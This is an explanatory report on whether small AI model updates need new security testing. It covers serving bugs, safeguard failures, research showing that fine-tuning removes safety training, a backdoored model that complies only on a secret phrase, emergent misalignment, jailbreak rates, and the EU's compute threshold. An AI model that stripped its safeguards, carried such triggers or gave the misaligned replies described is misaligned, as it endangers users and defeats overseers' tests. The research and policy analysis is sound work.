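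The routing fault at first affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. On 29 August, Anthropic made what it called a routine change to load balancing, the way it spreads requests across servers. The share of misrouted requests then rose, reaching 16% in the worst hour on 31 August. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong type of server during this period. Some people were affected much more than others, because follow-up messages tended to return to the same server. The fault was rarer on other companies' clouds. It peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's and affected less than 0.0004% on Google's.

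The fault in word selection began with a bug fix. Claude calculates a probability for each possible next word and then picks among the most likely. In December 2024, Anthropic found that its software sometimes dropped the most probable word when running on Google's TPU chips. Parts of the calculation used different levels of numerical precision and could rank different words first. Engineers added a workaround. In August 2025 they corrected the precision problem and removed the workaround, which they thought they no longer needed. But the workaround had also been hiding a separate bug in a shortcut for finding the most probable words. The shortcut occasionally returned completely wrong results, and the same prompt could succeed once and fail the next time.

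Anthropic's usual checks, including benchmarks, safety evaluations and trial releases to small groups, did not reveal the problem. One reason is that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so test scores did not reflect what users saw. Anthropic's privacy controls also limited engineers' access to users' conversations. With 0.8% of requests going to a wrong server, a tester who sent 100 independent requests would have had about a 55% chance of at least one being misrouted, and could easily have dismissed a single poor answer as noise. Testing in one long session would have been even less reliable, since most of the messages would probably have gone to the same server.

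A rule about major updates would not have caught these faults. Anthropic considered the load-balancing change standard and did not immediately connect it with that day's jump in complaints. Even a full retest of Sonnet 4 could have given good results if the testers' requests had gone to unaffected servers. A better check is to continually send the same questions to every server group and chip type in the live service and compare the answers. Anthropic said it would run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems, and it added a test for unexpected characters.

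The company described the damage as a loss of quality and gave no figures for refusals or resistance to attack. But a security test can miss this kind of damage too, because it covers only the servers that answer the red team's requests.

Anthropic had similar trouble in 2026. Its account, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, traces complaints about Claude Code and two related products to three changes. In March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning to make replies faster. Later that month, it introduced a bug that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning in some sessions. The bug had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of tests.

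In April, Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's system prompt that limited text between tool uses to 25 words and final replies to 100, unless a task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no decline. After the complaints, engineers removed lines from the prompt to measure each one's effect and used a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop for both models they examined. They withdrew the line four days after release. Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt. That way it doesn't have to decide which edits are major, and the plan is practical because automated tests cost much less than a red team.

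### Failures in 2026 that affected security controls

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that can summarise a user's emails and documents. Companies can label emails as confidential and set a data loss prevention policy meant to keep Copilot from processing them. On 21 January 2026, customers reported that Copilot Chat was using labelled emails anyway. In an advisory on 3 February, Microsoft blamed a "code issue" that let Copilot pick up items in the Sent Items and Drafts folders, according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026).

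According to Windows Report's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Summarized Confidential Emails Despite DLP Policies*, Microsoft said that its access controls had remained intact and that it had deployed a configuration update worldwide. In a statement published by WFMD, a spokesperson said the user had written the affected emails. That limits the harm, but the guardrail still failed to do what customers had bought it for, and, as TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* (2026) suggested, sent emails often include earlier messages from other people.

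The phrase "code issue" leaves open whether an update introduced the fault or whether it was there from the start. A regression test could have found it either way. After each change, a tester would place a labelled email containing a unique phrase in every mail folder, ask Copilot about it and check whether the phrase appeared in the reply. Testing only the inbox would have missed the fault, because it did not affect that folder.

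In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed a much longer lapse. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reported that filters meant to block help with biological weapons had not been working on the platforms where contractors talk to Claude and rate its answers. The gap lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic first released models with these filters, until April 2026. A setting intended only for internal use had turned off the filters and the logging. Roughly 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges.

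Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 5 to search the exchanges, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or deliberate red teaming. Staff read the other 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse, but the company concluded that other gaps of this kind were now more likely to exist.

This was a configuration error that had existed since the filters were introduced, not a faulty update. It still matters for retesting because Anthropic released several models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the error was in place. Security tests of each new model could have missed it unless the testers also tried the contractors' platforms.

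## Experiments on how much a small change can weaken a model's security

A company that does less testing for small updates is assuming that they have small effects on the model. Researchers can check this assumption by changing one thing about a model and asking it the same questions before and after. Most of these experiments measure whether the model still refuses harmful requests, or whether it starts to give harmful answers unprompted. Security involves more than this, but a model that refuses fewer harmful requests is easier for an attacker to misuse.

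### Fine-tuning on ten examples

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) describes an influential early experiment, done soon after OpenAI began letting customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo. The researchers fine-tuned that model and Meta's openly available Llama-2-7b-Chat, both of which had already had safety training. They gave each model 330 harmful requests, covering 11 kinds of use that Meta's and OpenAI's policies prohibit. GPT-4 scored the replies from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate is the share that got the worst score.

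| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before | GPT-3.5 Turbo, after | Llama-2-7b-Chat, before | Llama-2-7b-Chat, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% | 88.8% | 0.3% | 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% | 91.8% | 0.3% | 80.0% |
| 10 examples that encourage obedience but contain nothing harmful | 0% | 87.3% | 0% | 68.2% |
| Alpaca, a public set of ordinary instructions and answers | 5.5% | 31.8% | 0.3% | 16.1% |
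| Dolly, a similar public set | 4.5% | 23.9% | 0.6% | 12.1% |

The starting rates differ because each dataset had its own system prompt, which the researchers kept the same before and after training. Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20, and Llama's training adjusted its weights only five times. Using ten times as many examples raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate by only three more percentage points. The obedience examples are especially hard to screen out of training data, because OpenAI's moderation tool flagged none of them.

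Alpaca and Dolly are much closer to the past support conversations a retailer might use to fine-tune a model. Both are far larger than the harmful sets and did much less damage, but they still raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate more than fivefold. Qi and colleagues suggest that a model may partly forget its safety training, or that training it to be helpful may conflict with training it to refuse. Larger adjustments at each training step and smaller batches of examples generally made the damage worse, but repeating the data more often did not necessarily do so.

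Adding examples of refusals to the training data helped only partly. Mixing 250 of them into Alpaca reduced GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate after training from 31.8% to 21.8%. With 1,000 examples, the rate was 22.1%, still four times what it was before training.

Qi and colleagues also showed how a retest can miss the damage. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to comply with harmful requests only when they contained a secret phrase. Its harmfulness rate on the ordinary test was 4.2%, compared with 1.8% for the original model, but it rose to 63.3% when the phrase was added. A retailer that bought a model fine-tuned this way could rerun all its tests and find little wrong.

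### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025 Betley and colleagues found a less predictable effect when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. When asked questions unrelated to programming, the model sometimes recommended violence as a way to make quick money or argued for wiping out humanity. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. *Nature* published their paper, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, in January 2026.

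The share of misaligned replies depended on the questions. It was about 20% on eight questions that the researchers had picked afterwards because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions fixed in advance, it was 6%, according to Schreiber and Goldstein's *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026).

Researchers at OpenAI reproduced the effect and extended it to other subjects in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025). They trained GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 wrong answers about health, law, car maintenance and several other fields. Every set made the model broadly misaligned, while correct answers to the same questions did not. Subtly wrong advice made the model slightly more misaligned than absurd advice did, which makes the problem harder to catch by reading the training data.

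Wang and colleagues also found a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that they linked to toxic characters. Strengthening this pattern in the original model caused misalignment, and weakening it in the fine-tuned versions suppressed misalignment. This suggests that a little fine-tuning can have wide effects because the model already learned the bad behaviour from its original training text, and fine-tuning only has to bring it out.

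Other models are less easily affected. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 openly available models on insecure code, and a comparison copy of each on secure code. They ran every experiment twice, with different random choices during training. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B became significantly more misaligned both times. Three others did so in only one run, so the same model, data and settings could produce either a harmful update or an apparently harmless one.

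The length of training also mattered. On average, the affected models had learned 93% of the coding task before misalignment appeared. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping early would have avoided misalignment while keeping at least 90% of what the model had learned. But training on reckless medical advice made all 12 models misaligned, and so early that stopping in time always meant losing more than a tenth of the task.

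Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, kept the training procedure fixed and compared models. They fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets and measured eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and help with dangerous requests. For each behaviour they calculated a shift:

Δ = (after − before) / (1 − before)

"Before" and "after" are the shares of replies that show the behaviour. A rise from 20% to 60% gives Δ = 0.5, because 40 points is half of the largest possible increase. The average shift was 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, 0.306 for Llama-3.3-70B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Ministral also lost some general ability, which may account for part of its score. Qwen3.8-27B has an unusual design, and the fine-tuning method left part of most of its layers unchanged.

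Emergent misalignment may also be more fragile than the early results implied. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced it but found it highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training data. In *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) trained on harmless data about aesthetic preferences and still classed 5.9% of the coherent replies as misaligned. Another team had reported 4.0% after training on deliberately bad code. Either harmless data can cause as much misalignment as bad code, or the eight questions usually used to test for misalignment don't reliably distinguish their effects.

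### Rounding and the mix of training data

Unlike fine-tuning, rounding a model's weights to save memory isn't meant to change how the model behaves, but Kaya's experiments on compressed models show that the size of the rounding errors still matters. If W is the original weights and E is the errors from 4-bit rounding, the compressed model's weights are W + E. Kaya also built versions with weights W + aE, where a was −1, ½ or 2.

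Llama-3.2-3B's compliance with jailbreak prompts fell almost linearly, by about 7 percentage points for each unit of a. At a = ½, compliance had already dropped by 5.8 points, but the model predicted ordinary text almost as well as the original, so it would probably have passed a quality check. But individual random errors of the same size in Kaya's experiment changed compliance by between −7.3 and +6.5 points, although their average effect was almost zero.

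Other research on compression has also produced mixed results. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) reports that moderate compression after training may even make a model harder to jailbreak, whereas methods that include rounding in training tend to weaken its safeguards.

Adding clean data to a training set can make a model give misaligned replies more often. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, trained Qwen3-8B on examples of gaming a test, each with a system prompt that asked for this. Under that prompt, 6.7% of the model's replies to unrelated questions were misaligned. The figure rose to 15.7% when clean examples with an ordinary prompt made up four fifths of the training data.

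### Updates that left safeguards intact or improved them

Many changes do little or no harm. For 12 of their 13 datasets, Domingues and colleagues also trained each model on the same questions with good answers, using identical settings, and the average shift was close to zero. This seems to conflict with the damage from training on Alpaca in 2023, but the models, training methods and tests all differed. The answers may also explain some of the difference, since Alpaca's were written only to be useful, while the good answers here were chosen as examples of good behaviour.

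A small change can also repair a model. Wang and colleagues took a version of GPT-4o that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and trained it further on harmless examples. The misalignment disappeared after 200 examples.

Conversely, a whole stage of training can have little effect on safety. An interpretability team at Google DeepMind found that most of Gemini's safety properties seem to come from initial training and supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example answers. Later stages, such as reinforcement learning, appeared to contribute much less. The team warned that this might not hold for other companies' models or future versions of Gemini.

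Developers also use updates to strengthen safeguards. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 had improved significantly at not cooperating with misuse, partly because of a new safety training method.

*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports a search for universal jailbreaks, meaning techniques that succeed more than 75% of the time in at least one field of misuse. The testers found none for Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, or the newest Claude and GPT models. By this measure the updates left security unchanged, but a model could become much easier to attack without any technique passing the 75% threshold.

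A more sensitive test did find differences. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) attacked three Claude models with the same 7,826 harmful requests, using two automated methods. One kept revising its prompts based on the model's replies, and the other reworded each request persuasively and tried it once. Franco counted an attack as successful only if at least four of five AI judges agreed that the reply was harmful.

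| Successful attacks | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both methods together | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Repeated revision | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| One persuasive rewording | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Cybersecurity requests only | 9.24% | 0.28% | 1.17% |
| Child safety requests only | 10.78% | 5.15% | 5.02% |

Fable 5 was harder to attack than Opus 4.8, but Fable 5.1 was easier to attack overall than either, even though its version number rose by only 0.1. Fable 5.1 still resisted attacks involving child safety about as well as Fable 5 did, and resisted cybersecurity attacks far better than Opus 4.8.

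The size of the decline is uncertain because Franco used a newer attacking model against Fable 5.1 than against the other two. Fable 5 also gave no answer to 44% of the attempts, compared with 24% for Fable 5.1. Among the attempts each model answered, repeated revision succeeded at fairly similar rates, 9.7% for Fable 5 and 12.1% for Fable 5.1. The gap for persuasive rewording remained large, at 0.7% for Fable 5 and 9.5% for Fable 5.1.

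### How well the size of a change predicts its effect

More of the same change often weakens a model further. Kaya's scaled rounding errors are the clearest case, and emergent misalignment tended to appear late in training on insecure code. But size doesn't reliably predict the damage when comparing different kinds of change. For example, training Llama-2 on ten harmful examples weakened it more than a full pass through Alpaca.

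A little geometry explains how both can be true. Imagine a model's weights as a point in a space with billions of dimensions, and an update as a move of distance d through it. For a small move, the change in how often the model refuses harmful requests is roughly

s × d × cos θ

where s is the rate at which refusals change in the most sensitive direction, and θ is the angle between that direction and the move. If the direction stays the same, doubling d doubles the effect, which matches Kaya's nearly straight line. A move in a random direction is usually almost at right angles to the sensitive one, so cos θ is close to zero and the move may do little. Training on harmful examples pushes the weights in a direction that makes refusals rarer, so even a short move can do a lot.

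The formula is an approximation that fails for large changes to the weights, and it doesn't cover changes to anything else, such as the discarded instructions that xAI accidentally restored to Grok. But it does show why a threshold based on effort is incomplete. Training compute, which the European Commission's one-third test uses, is at best a rough guide to d and gives no information about θ.

A developer can get some idea of θ from the content of the update. Bad advice or insecure code in the training data is a clear warning sign, though ordinary-looking data doesn't guarantee safety. Experience with similar updates also helps. For example, a fraud detection company that retrains its model every month with the same settings can learn how much the results usually vary. Even then, Schreiber and Goldstein's paired runs show that repeating the same training can give different results.

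An update's small size alone is therefore a weak reason to skip security checks altogether. A basic check doesn't have to take much work, since Qi and colleagues detected severe damage with 330 requests and an automated judge. But that check would have missed the model with the secret phrase, so it can't replace red teaming for an update with other warning signs.

### Which results apply to leading commercial models

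The exact figures for compression are the least likely to carry over to larger models, since *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* cites evidence that larger models behave more consistently across compression methods. A retailer that downloads a small model and runs it on its own computers still has reason to test each compressed copy.

Larger models are not necessarily safer to fine-tune. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* reports that, among 24 models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights, the larger ones learned harmful behaviour more readily from small amounts of bad data. Schreiber and Goldstein also found more emergent misalignment in larger models, and saw it consistently only in those with more than 200 billion weights. Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship with size, but their largest model had 70 billion weights. Their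 two newest models were the least affected, so design and original training may matter as much as size.

Some of the fine-tuning results come from commercial models. Qi and colleagues used GPT-3.5 Turbo, and three separate teams have observed emergent misalignment in GPT-4o. Both models are old as of late 2026, and newer ones may resist such training better. Providers can also screen customers' training data and filter out harmful replies, so a weakened model may do less damage in a commercial service than the same weights would on a private computer. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* found that GPT models remained vulnerable to harmful fine-tuning despite screening of the training data.

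The results for Gemini and Claude need no such extrapolation, because they come from leading developers' own models. However, Google DeepMind's finding is about whole stages of training, not small updates. Franco's comparison is the closest to a security test of ordinary commercial updates. It can show that a release with a small increase in version number may be easier to attack, but not whether the underlying change was small, because outsiders do not know what Anthropic changed between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

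## The European Commission's test of one third of the original training compute

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, places duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models. These models can perform many tasks, and other businesses build them into their own products, as the retailer does with its rented language model. A provider has to document its model, give technical information to the businesses that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act adds duties for models with "systemic risk", a category for the most capable models, which might, for example, help someone develop a biological weapon or mount a large cyberattack. Their providers must also test them, including with simulated attacks, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

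Each of these duties belongs to the provider of a particular model. When a second company changes the model, the authorities need to know whether it is still the first company's model or a new one with a new provider. Recital 97, in the Act's explanatory preamble, says that general-purpose models "may be modified or fine-tuned into new models", but the Act sets no conditions for when that happens. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*, published in July 2025, provide a test based on training compute. The guidelines are not binding, since only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

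### How the one-third line works

The Commission calls a company that changes someone else's model a downstream modifier. The company becomes the provider of the modified model only if its change significantly alters the model's generality (the range of tasks it can do), capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission cites its handbook on EU product rules, under which important changes to a product's performance, purpose or type can make it a new product. Product law calls such a change a "substantial modification".

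Generality and capability are hard to measure, so the Commission offers an indicator that a company can calculate. A change probably creates a new model if it uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If the original took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP. A company that trains the model further becomes a provider if it uses 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but not if it uses 9 × 10²⁴.

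Developers often keep their training compute secret. If someone modifying a model can't be expected to know the figure and can't estimate it, they instead use a third of either 10²⁵ or 10²³ FLOP. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is capable enough to pose systemic risk. The Commission generally treats a model trained with more than 10²³ FLOP as general-purpose if it produces language, images or video.

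| What the modifier knows about the original model | Calculation | Line for the modification |
|---|---|---|
| It took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train | One third of 3 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Compute unknown, systemic risk | One third of 10²⁵ | About 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Compute unknown, no systemic risk | One third of 10²³ | About 3.3 × 10²² FLOP |

The result therefore depends on whether the company modifying a model knows how much compute the original training took. A company that uses 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to modify the model in the first row is below the threshold if it knows the original figure and above it if it doesn't. The Commission also accepts any estimate that the provider believes to be accurate within 30%. An original model reported at 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP might have taken between 2.1 and 3.9 × 10²⁵, which would put the true threshold between 0.7 and 1.3 × 10²⁵.

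The Commission set the threshold as a fraction of the original compute so that it would treat large and small models alike. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of weights multiplied by the amount of training data, so training on the same extra data takes more compute for a larger model. A third of the original compute corresponds to about a third of the original data, whatever the model's size.

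For models with systemic risk, companies have to count more than the compute used for the training itself. If a company generates 100 examples with an AI model, keeps the best ten for training and doesn't make the data public, it counts the compute used to generate all 100. It doesn't have to count compute used for evaluations or red teaming, so testing a modified model more thoroughly can't cause the company to exceed the one-third threshold.

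The Commission expects a change of this size to matter for several reasons. Authorities and customers may need to know how the model has changed, and so much extra training probably used enough new data to raise copyright questions. For models with systemic risk, the Commission also argues that the original provider could not reasonably have foreseen how the change would affect the risk.

A modifier that exceeds the one-third threshold generally has to document only its own changes and new training data. But if the original model had systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too. The modifier must then notify the Commission within two weeks and meet the obligations for models with systemic risk, including testing the modified model.

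The European Commission set the threshold high so that the vast majority of developers could build on existing models without an excessive regulatory burden, as it explains in its published answers to common questions. It acknowledges in the guidelines that few modifications may currently reach one third, but expects the number to grow as companies use more compute to modify models. The retailer could fine-tune a model on all its past support conversations and stay far below the threshold.

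The guidelines present the threshold as less strict than the answers do. In the guidelines, one third of the original training compute is an "indicative criterion", so a change that uses less could still count as significant. In the answers, the Commission writes that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" when they use more than a third. A company that read only the answers would conclude that a change using less compute never counts.

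If the retailer fine-tunes a rented model through the provider's API, it is unclear whether the retailer or the provider has modified it. The Commission says this depends on the case and that control over the weights may be an important factor, so a provider that keeps the new weights on its own servers might count as the modifier. The Commission also doesn't explain how to add up successive changes. Five companies could take turns training the same open model, each using a fifth of the original compute. None would reach the one-third threshold, though together they would have used as much compute as the original developer.

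### Why the original provider never makes a new model by updating

The one-third test does not apply to the provider, the company that made the model. The Commission considers a general-purpose model's lifecycle to start with the large pre-training run, the long first stage in which the model learns general abilities from a huge collection of data. Any work that the provider, or others on its behalf, do on the model after that run starts is part of the same lifecycle, even if it happens after release.

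Suppose a provider trains a model with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and, a year after release, trains it further with another 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission considers the result the same model. If a different company downloaded the weights and did the same further training, it would become the provider of a new model, even though the two resulting models could behave identically.

The Commission's draft, open for consultation from 22 April to 22 May 2025, also applied a compute threshold to changes made by the original provider. In *Guidelines on the scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), the law firm Orrick compared the draft with the final text and found that the final threshold applies only to downstream companies. The Commission explains that developers work in overlapping steps, compressing models, merging their weights or training one model to imitate another, which makes it hard to say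 where one model ends and the next begins.

The asymmetry makes sense if the purpose is to assign responsibility. The original provider already has all the duties, including keeping the model's documentation up to date and, if there is systemic risk, continuously assessing and reducing it. Calling its updated model a new one would not make anyone else responsible. A threshold might also have encouraged providers to think they could ignore smaller changes.

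For retesting, the one-third test works in the opposite way to the British provision on major updates. Under the Commission's guidelines, a provider's update to its own model never creates a new model, however large the update, so something else has to prompt a fresh assessment.

### What the EU code of practice requires when a model changes

The voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* sets out detailed commitments for models with systemic risk in its Safety and Security chapter, written by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues. Providers can sign the code to help show that they comply with the Act. A provider that doesn't sign has to demonstrate compliance in some other way and can expect more questions from the Commission's AI Office, including about its modifications.

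Before releasing a model, a signatory sends the AI Office a report justifying its conclusion that the model's systemic risks are acceptable. It must also list the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. Later, it must update the report whenever it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" the justification. The code gives these examples:

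- One of the conditions that the provider listed has come about.
- The model's capabilities, tendencies or opportunities to act have changed materially, for instance through further training, new tools or more computing power while it answers.
- People are using the model in materially different ways, or have built it into different systems.
- The model, or a similar one, has been involved in a serious incident or a near miss.
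- New findings or better testing methods suggest that the earlier assessment was materially wrong.

These triggers suit security testing much better than the one-third threshold because they concern whether the old evidence still supports the old conclusion. They can cover a new tool, which requires no training, and new research findings about a model that hasn't changed. "Materially" is about as vague as "major", but the provider has to write down in advance what would change its conclusion, and the AI Office can later hold it to that list.

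| Situation | What the signatory does | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| It plans a change that undermines the justification | Full risk assessment and updated report | Before releasing the change |
| It learns of other grounds, such as an incident | Full risk assessment and updated report | Within a reasonable time |
| It has approved an updated report | Gives the AI Office access | Five business days |
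| The model is among its most capable on the market | Updated report, even without a trigger | At least every six months, with exceptions |

A signatory acting in good faith can deliver a report up to 15 business days late if it promptly sends a shorter interim version. In a full assessment, the provider identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one with tests such as red teaming, and decides whether they are acceptable. Unlike a developer following the British provision, the provider can reuse any parts of earlier assessments that still apply.

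Between full assessments, signatories run lighter tests, which can be automatic, at points they choose. These might come after a certain time or amount of training compute, or when signatories give more people access. Reaching a compute threshold only prompts one of these lighter tests, but a worrying result can lead to a full assessment.

Developers have reason to object to a fixed six-month timetable, because risks don't change on a fixed schedule. A company could spend weeks reporting on a model that has barely changed, when its staff could have been testing one that had. The code partly allows for this by letting a signatory skip the six-monthly update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and opportunities to act have not changed since the last report, or if the signatory will release a more capable model in less than a month.

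But the exception for unchanged models is narrow. Read literally, it stops applying after any change at all, whereas the triggers apply only to material changes. A provider that adjusts its model every few weeks would rarely qualify. That may be useful, because a series of small updates, none material on its own, would still lead to a new report within six months.

The third way to avoid the six-monthly update is to show that a model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference must have been through the full assessment, with a report to the AI Office, or have been on the market before the chapter came out. The provider must also know its design and safeguards well and have no other reason to think its risks unacceptable. The new model then has to meet three conditions for each risk:

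1. The provider foresees no materially different way in which the model could cause the harm.
2. The model scores no higher than the reference on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible differences or minor gains that don't materially increase the risk.
3. The provider knows of no difference in design, behaviour or safeguards that it could reasonably expect to increase the risk materially, and has no other reason to think the risk has grown.

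*The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of a company that trains Opus, Sonnet and Haiku at the same time (Anthropic's names for its large, medium and small models). If the company can show that Opus is safe and protects the others in a similar way, it has little left to do for Sonnet and Haiku. Under the exemption, a provider also doesn't have to give outside evaluators free access for monitoring after release, or publish a summary of its report.

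This is sensible for a smaller model with the same safeguards. It is riskier for an altered copy, since the benchmark condition appears to be about capability. Some of Kadadekar's compressed models, for example, lost refusals but not text quality. Only the third condition would stop a provider from treating such a copy as similarly safe, and it depends on what the provider already knows. A provider that hadn't tested refusals might not know they had changed.

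The whole chapter concerns systemic risks, and signatories must always consider four of them: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and large-scale manipulation. An update that made the retailer's assistant more likely to reveal a customer's address would probably not require a new report, so the retailer would have to find that weakness itself.

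### Enforcement since August 2026

On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce the duties on general-purpose models, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reported. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, require a provider to reduce risks or withdraw the model, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

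The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. According to Mondaq, one set of requests covered safety, security, independent evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The Commission has not named the recipients, though its executive vice-president for technology, Henna Virkkunen, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

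Such requests usually come before any formal proceedings. The questions about monitoring matter for updates because a provider that doesn't monitor its released models is unlikely to notice when its justification no longer holds. Neither set of questions was about whether a modified model had become a new one, so the requests give little idea of how strictly the AI Office would apply the one-third threshold.

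### How well compute measures a change

The main advantage of compute is that a company can calculate it before training begins. It requires no agreement about which behaviours matter or how to test them, and it gives a single number that an official can check against records. The Commission calls compute an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capability, but considers it the most suitable one available.

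Its weakness is clearest for fine-tuning. Suppose a company fine-tunes a model on 6,000 examples of about 500 tokens each, a token being a word or part of a word. That makes 3 million tokens. Suppose also that the original developer pre-trained the model on 18 trillion. The number of weights is the same in both cases and cancels out, so the share of the original compute is approximately

3,000,000 ÷ 18,000,000,000,000 = 1 ÷ 6,000,000

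The company would have to train on 6 trillion tokens, two million times as many, to reach the one-third threshold. Yet fine-tuning on 6,000 examples was enough to cause emergent misalignment in GPT-4o, and Qi and colleagues undid most of a model's safety training with ten examples. Changing a system prompt, removing a filter or adding a refund tool uses no training compute.

The threshold is still useful for the Commission's purposes. Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples raises no great copyright question, and it would be odd to make a company take on a provider's duties for every small fine-tune. The argument about systemic risk is weaker. The Commission seems to assume that the original provider can foresee the effects of modifications below one third of the original compute, but not above it. The fine-tuning experiments suggest that the provider often can't foresee the effects of small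 modifications either.

The code of practice partly addresses this by requiring signatories to make their safeguards robust against attacks, including attempts to remove them by fine-tuning. A provider that releases its weights therefore has to consider what others could do with a small budget, even though it can't inspect each modified copy. It can test a sample of likely modifications, such as training on harmful examples, but not every dataset a customer might use.

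Recent figures from Anthropic show a further problem, which also affects the lifecycle rule. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), chief scientist Jakub Pachocki proposed that developers compare models by their pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after pretraining. Kaplan (2026) replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* by publishing Anthropic's losses and pointing out that the measure misses everything a model gains from later reinforcement learning. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported some of the figures in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, along with scores on a capability index that Anthropic uses.

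| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Almost the same as the next two | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | Almost the same | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Almost the same | 140 |
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four OpenAI models but scored well below o3. The three Claude models had nearly identical losses, which suggests that Anthropic built them on the same pre-training run. If it did, the Commission would regard them as one model, despite the ten-point rise in capability. The same may be true of GPT-4o, o1 and o3, which OpenAI sold under different names and whose scores differ by 22 points.

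Training compute is a better measure than loss in that it includes reinforcement learning. But the figures don't include how much compute went into each stage, so they can't show whether any of these gains took more than a third of the original training compute.

Better methods also increase what a given amount of compute can do. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December that many recent gains in capability had come from better algorithms, as IT之家 reported in *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some of the most capable models anywhere. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that the training compute needed to reach the same capability falls about sixfold each year.

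At that rate, a model that took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train would take 5 × 10²⁴ a year later. The one-third threshold for modifying the original would still be 10²⁵ FLOP, enough to train two equally capable models from scratch. Epoch AI's estimate is an average for leading models and may not hold for fine-tuning. Still, a modifier working a year or two after the original developer can probably achieve much more with a third of the original compute than the Commission's comparison implies.

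Anthropic nevertheless supports using compute in regulation. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes safety rules for models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, but only if the developer also earns more than $500 million from AI or spends more than $1 billion on AI research and development. Compute is easier to defend in this role because it only identifies the models that deserve attention, and tests then determine how dangerous they are. The one-third threshold is used to estimate the effect of a change without testing the changed model, which is harder.

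The Commission has said it may revise its approach as the technology develops and will keep looking for other ways to assess generality and capability, possibly including benchmarks. Researchers at its Joint Research Centre have worked on an alternative that compares how the original and modified models behave.

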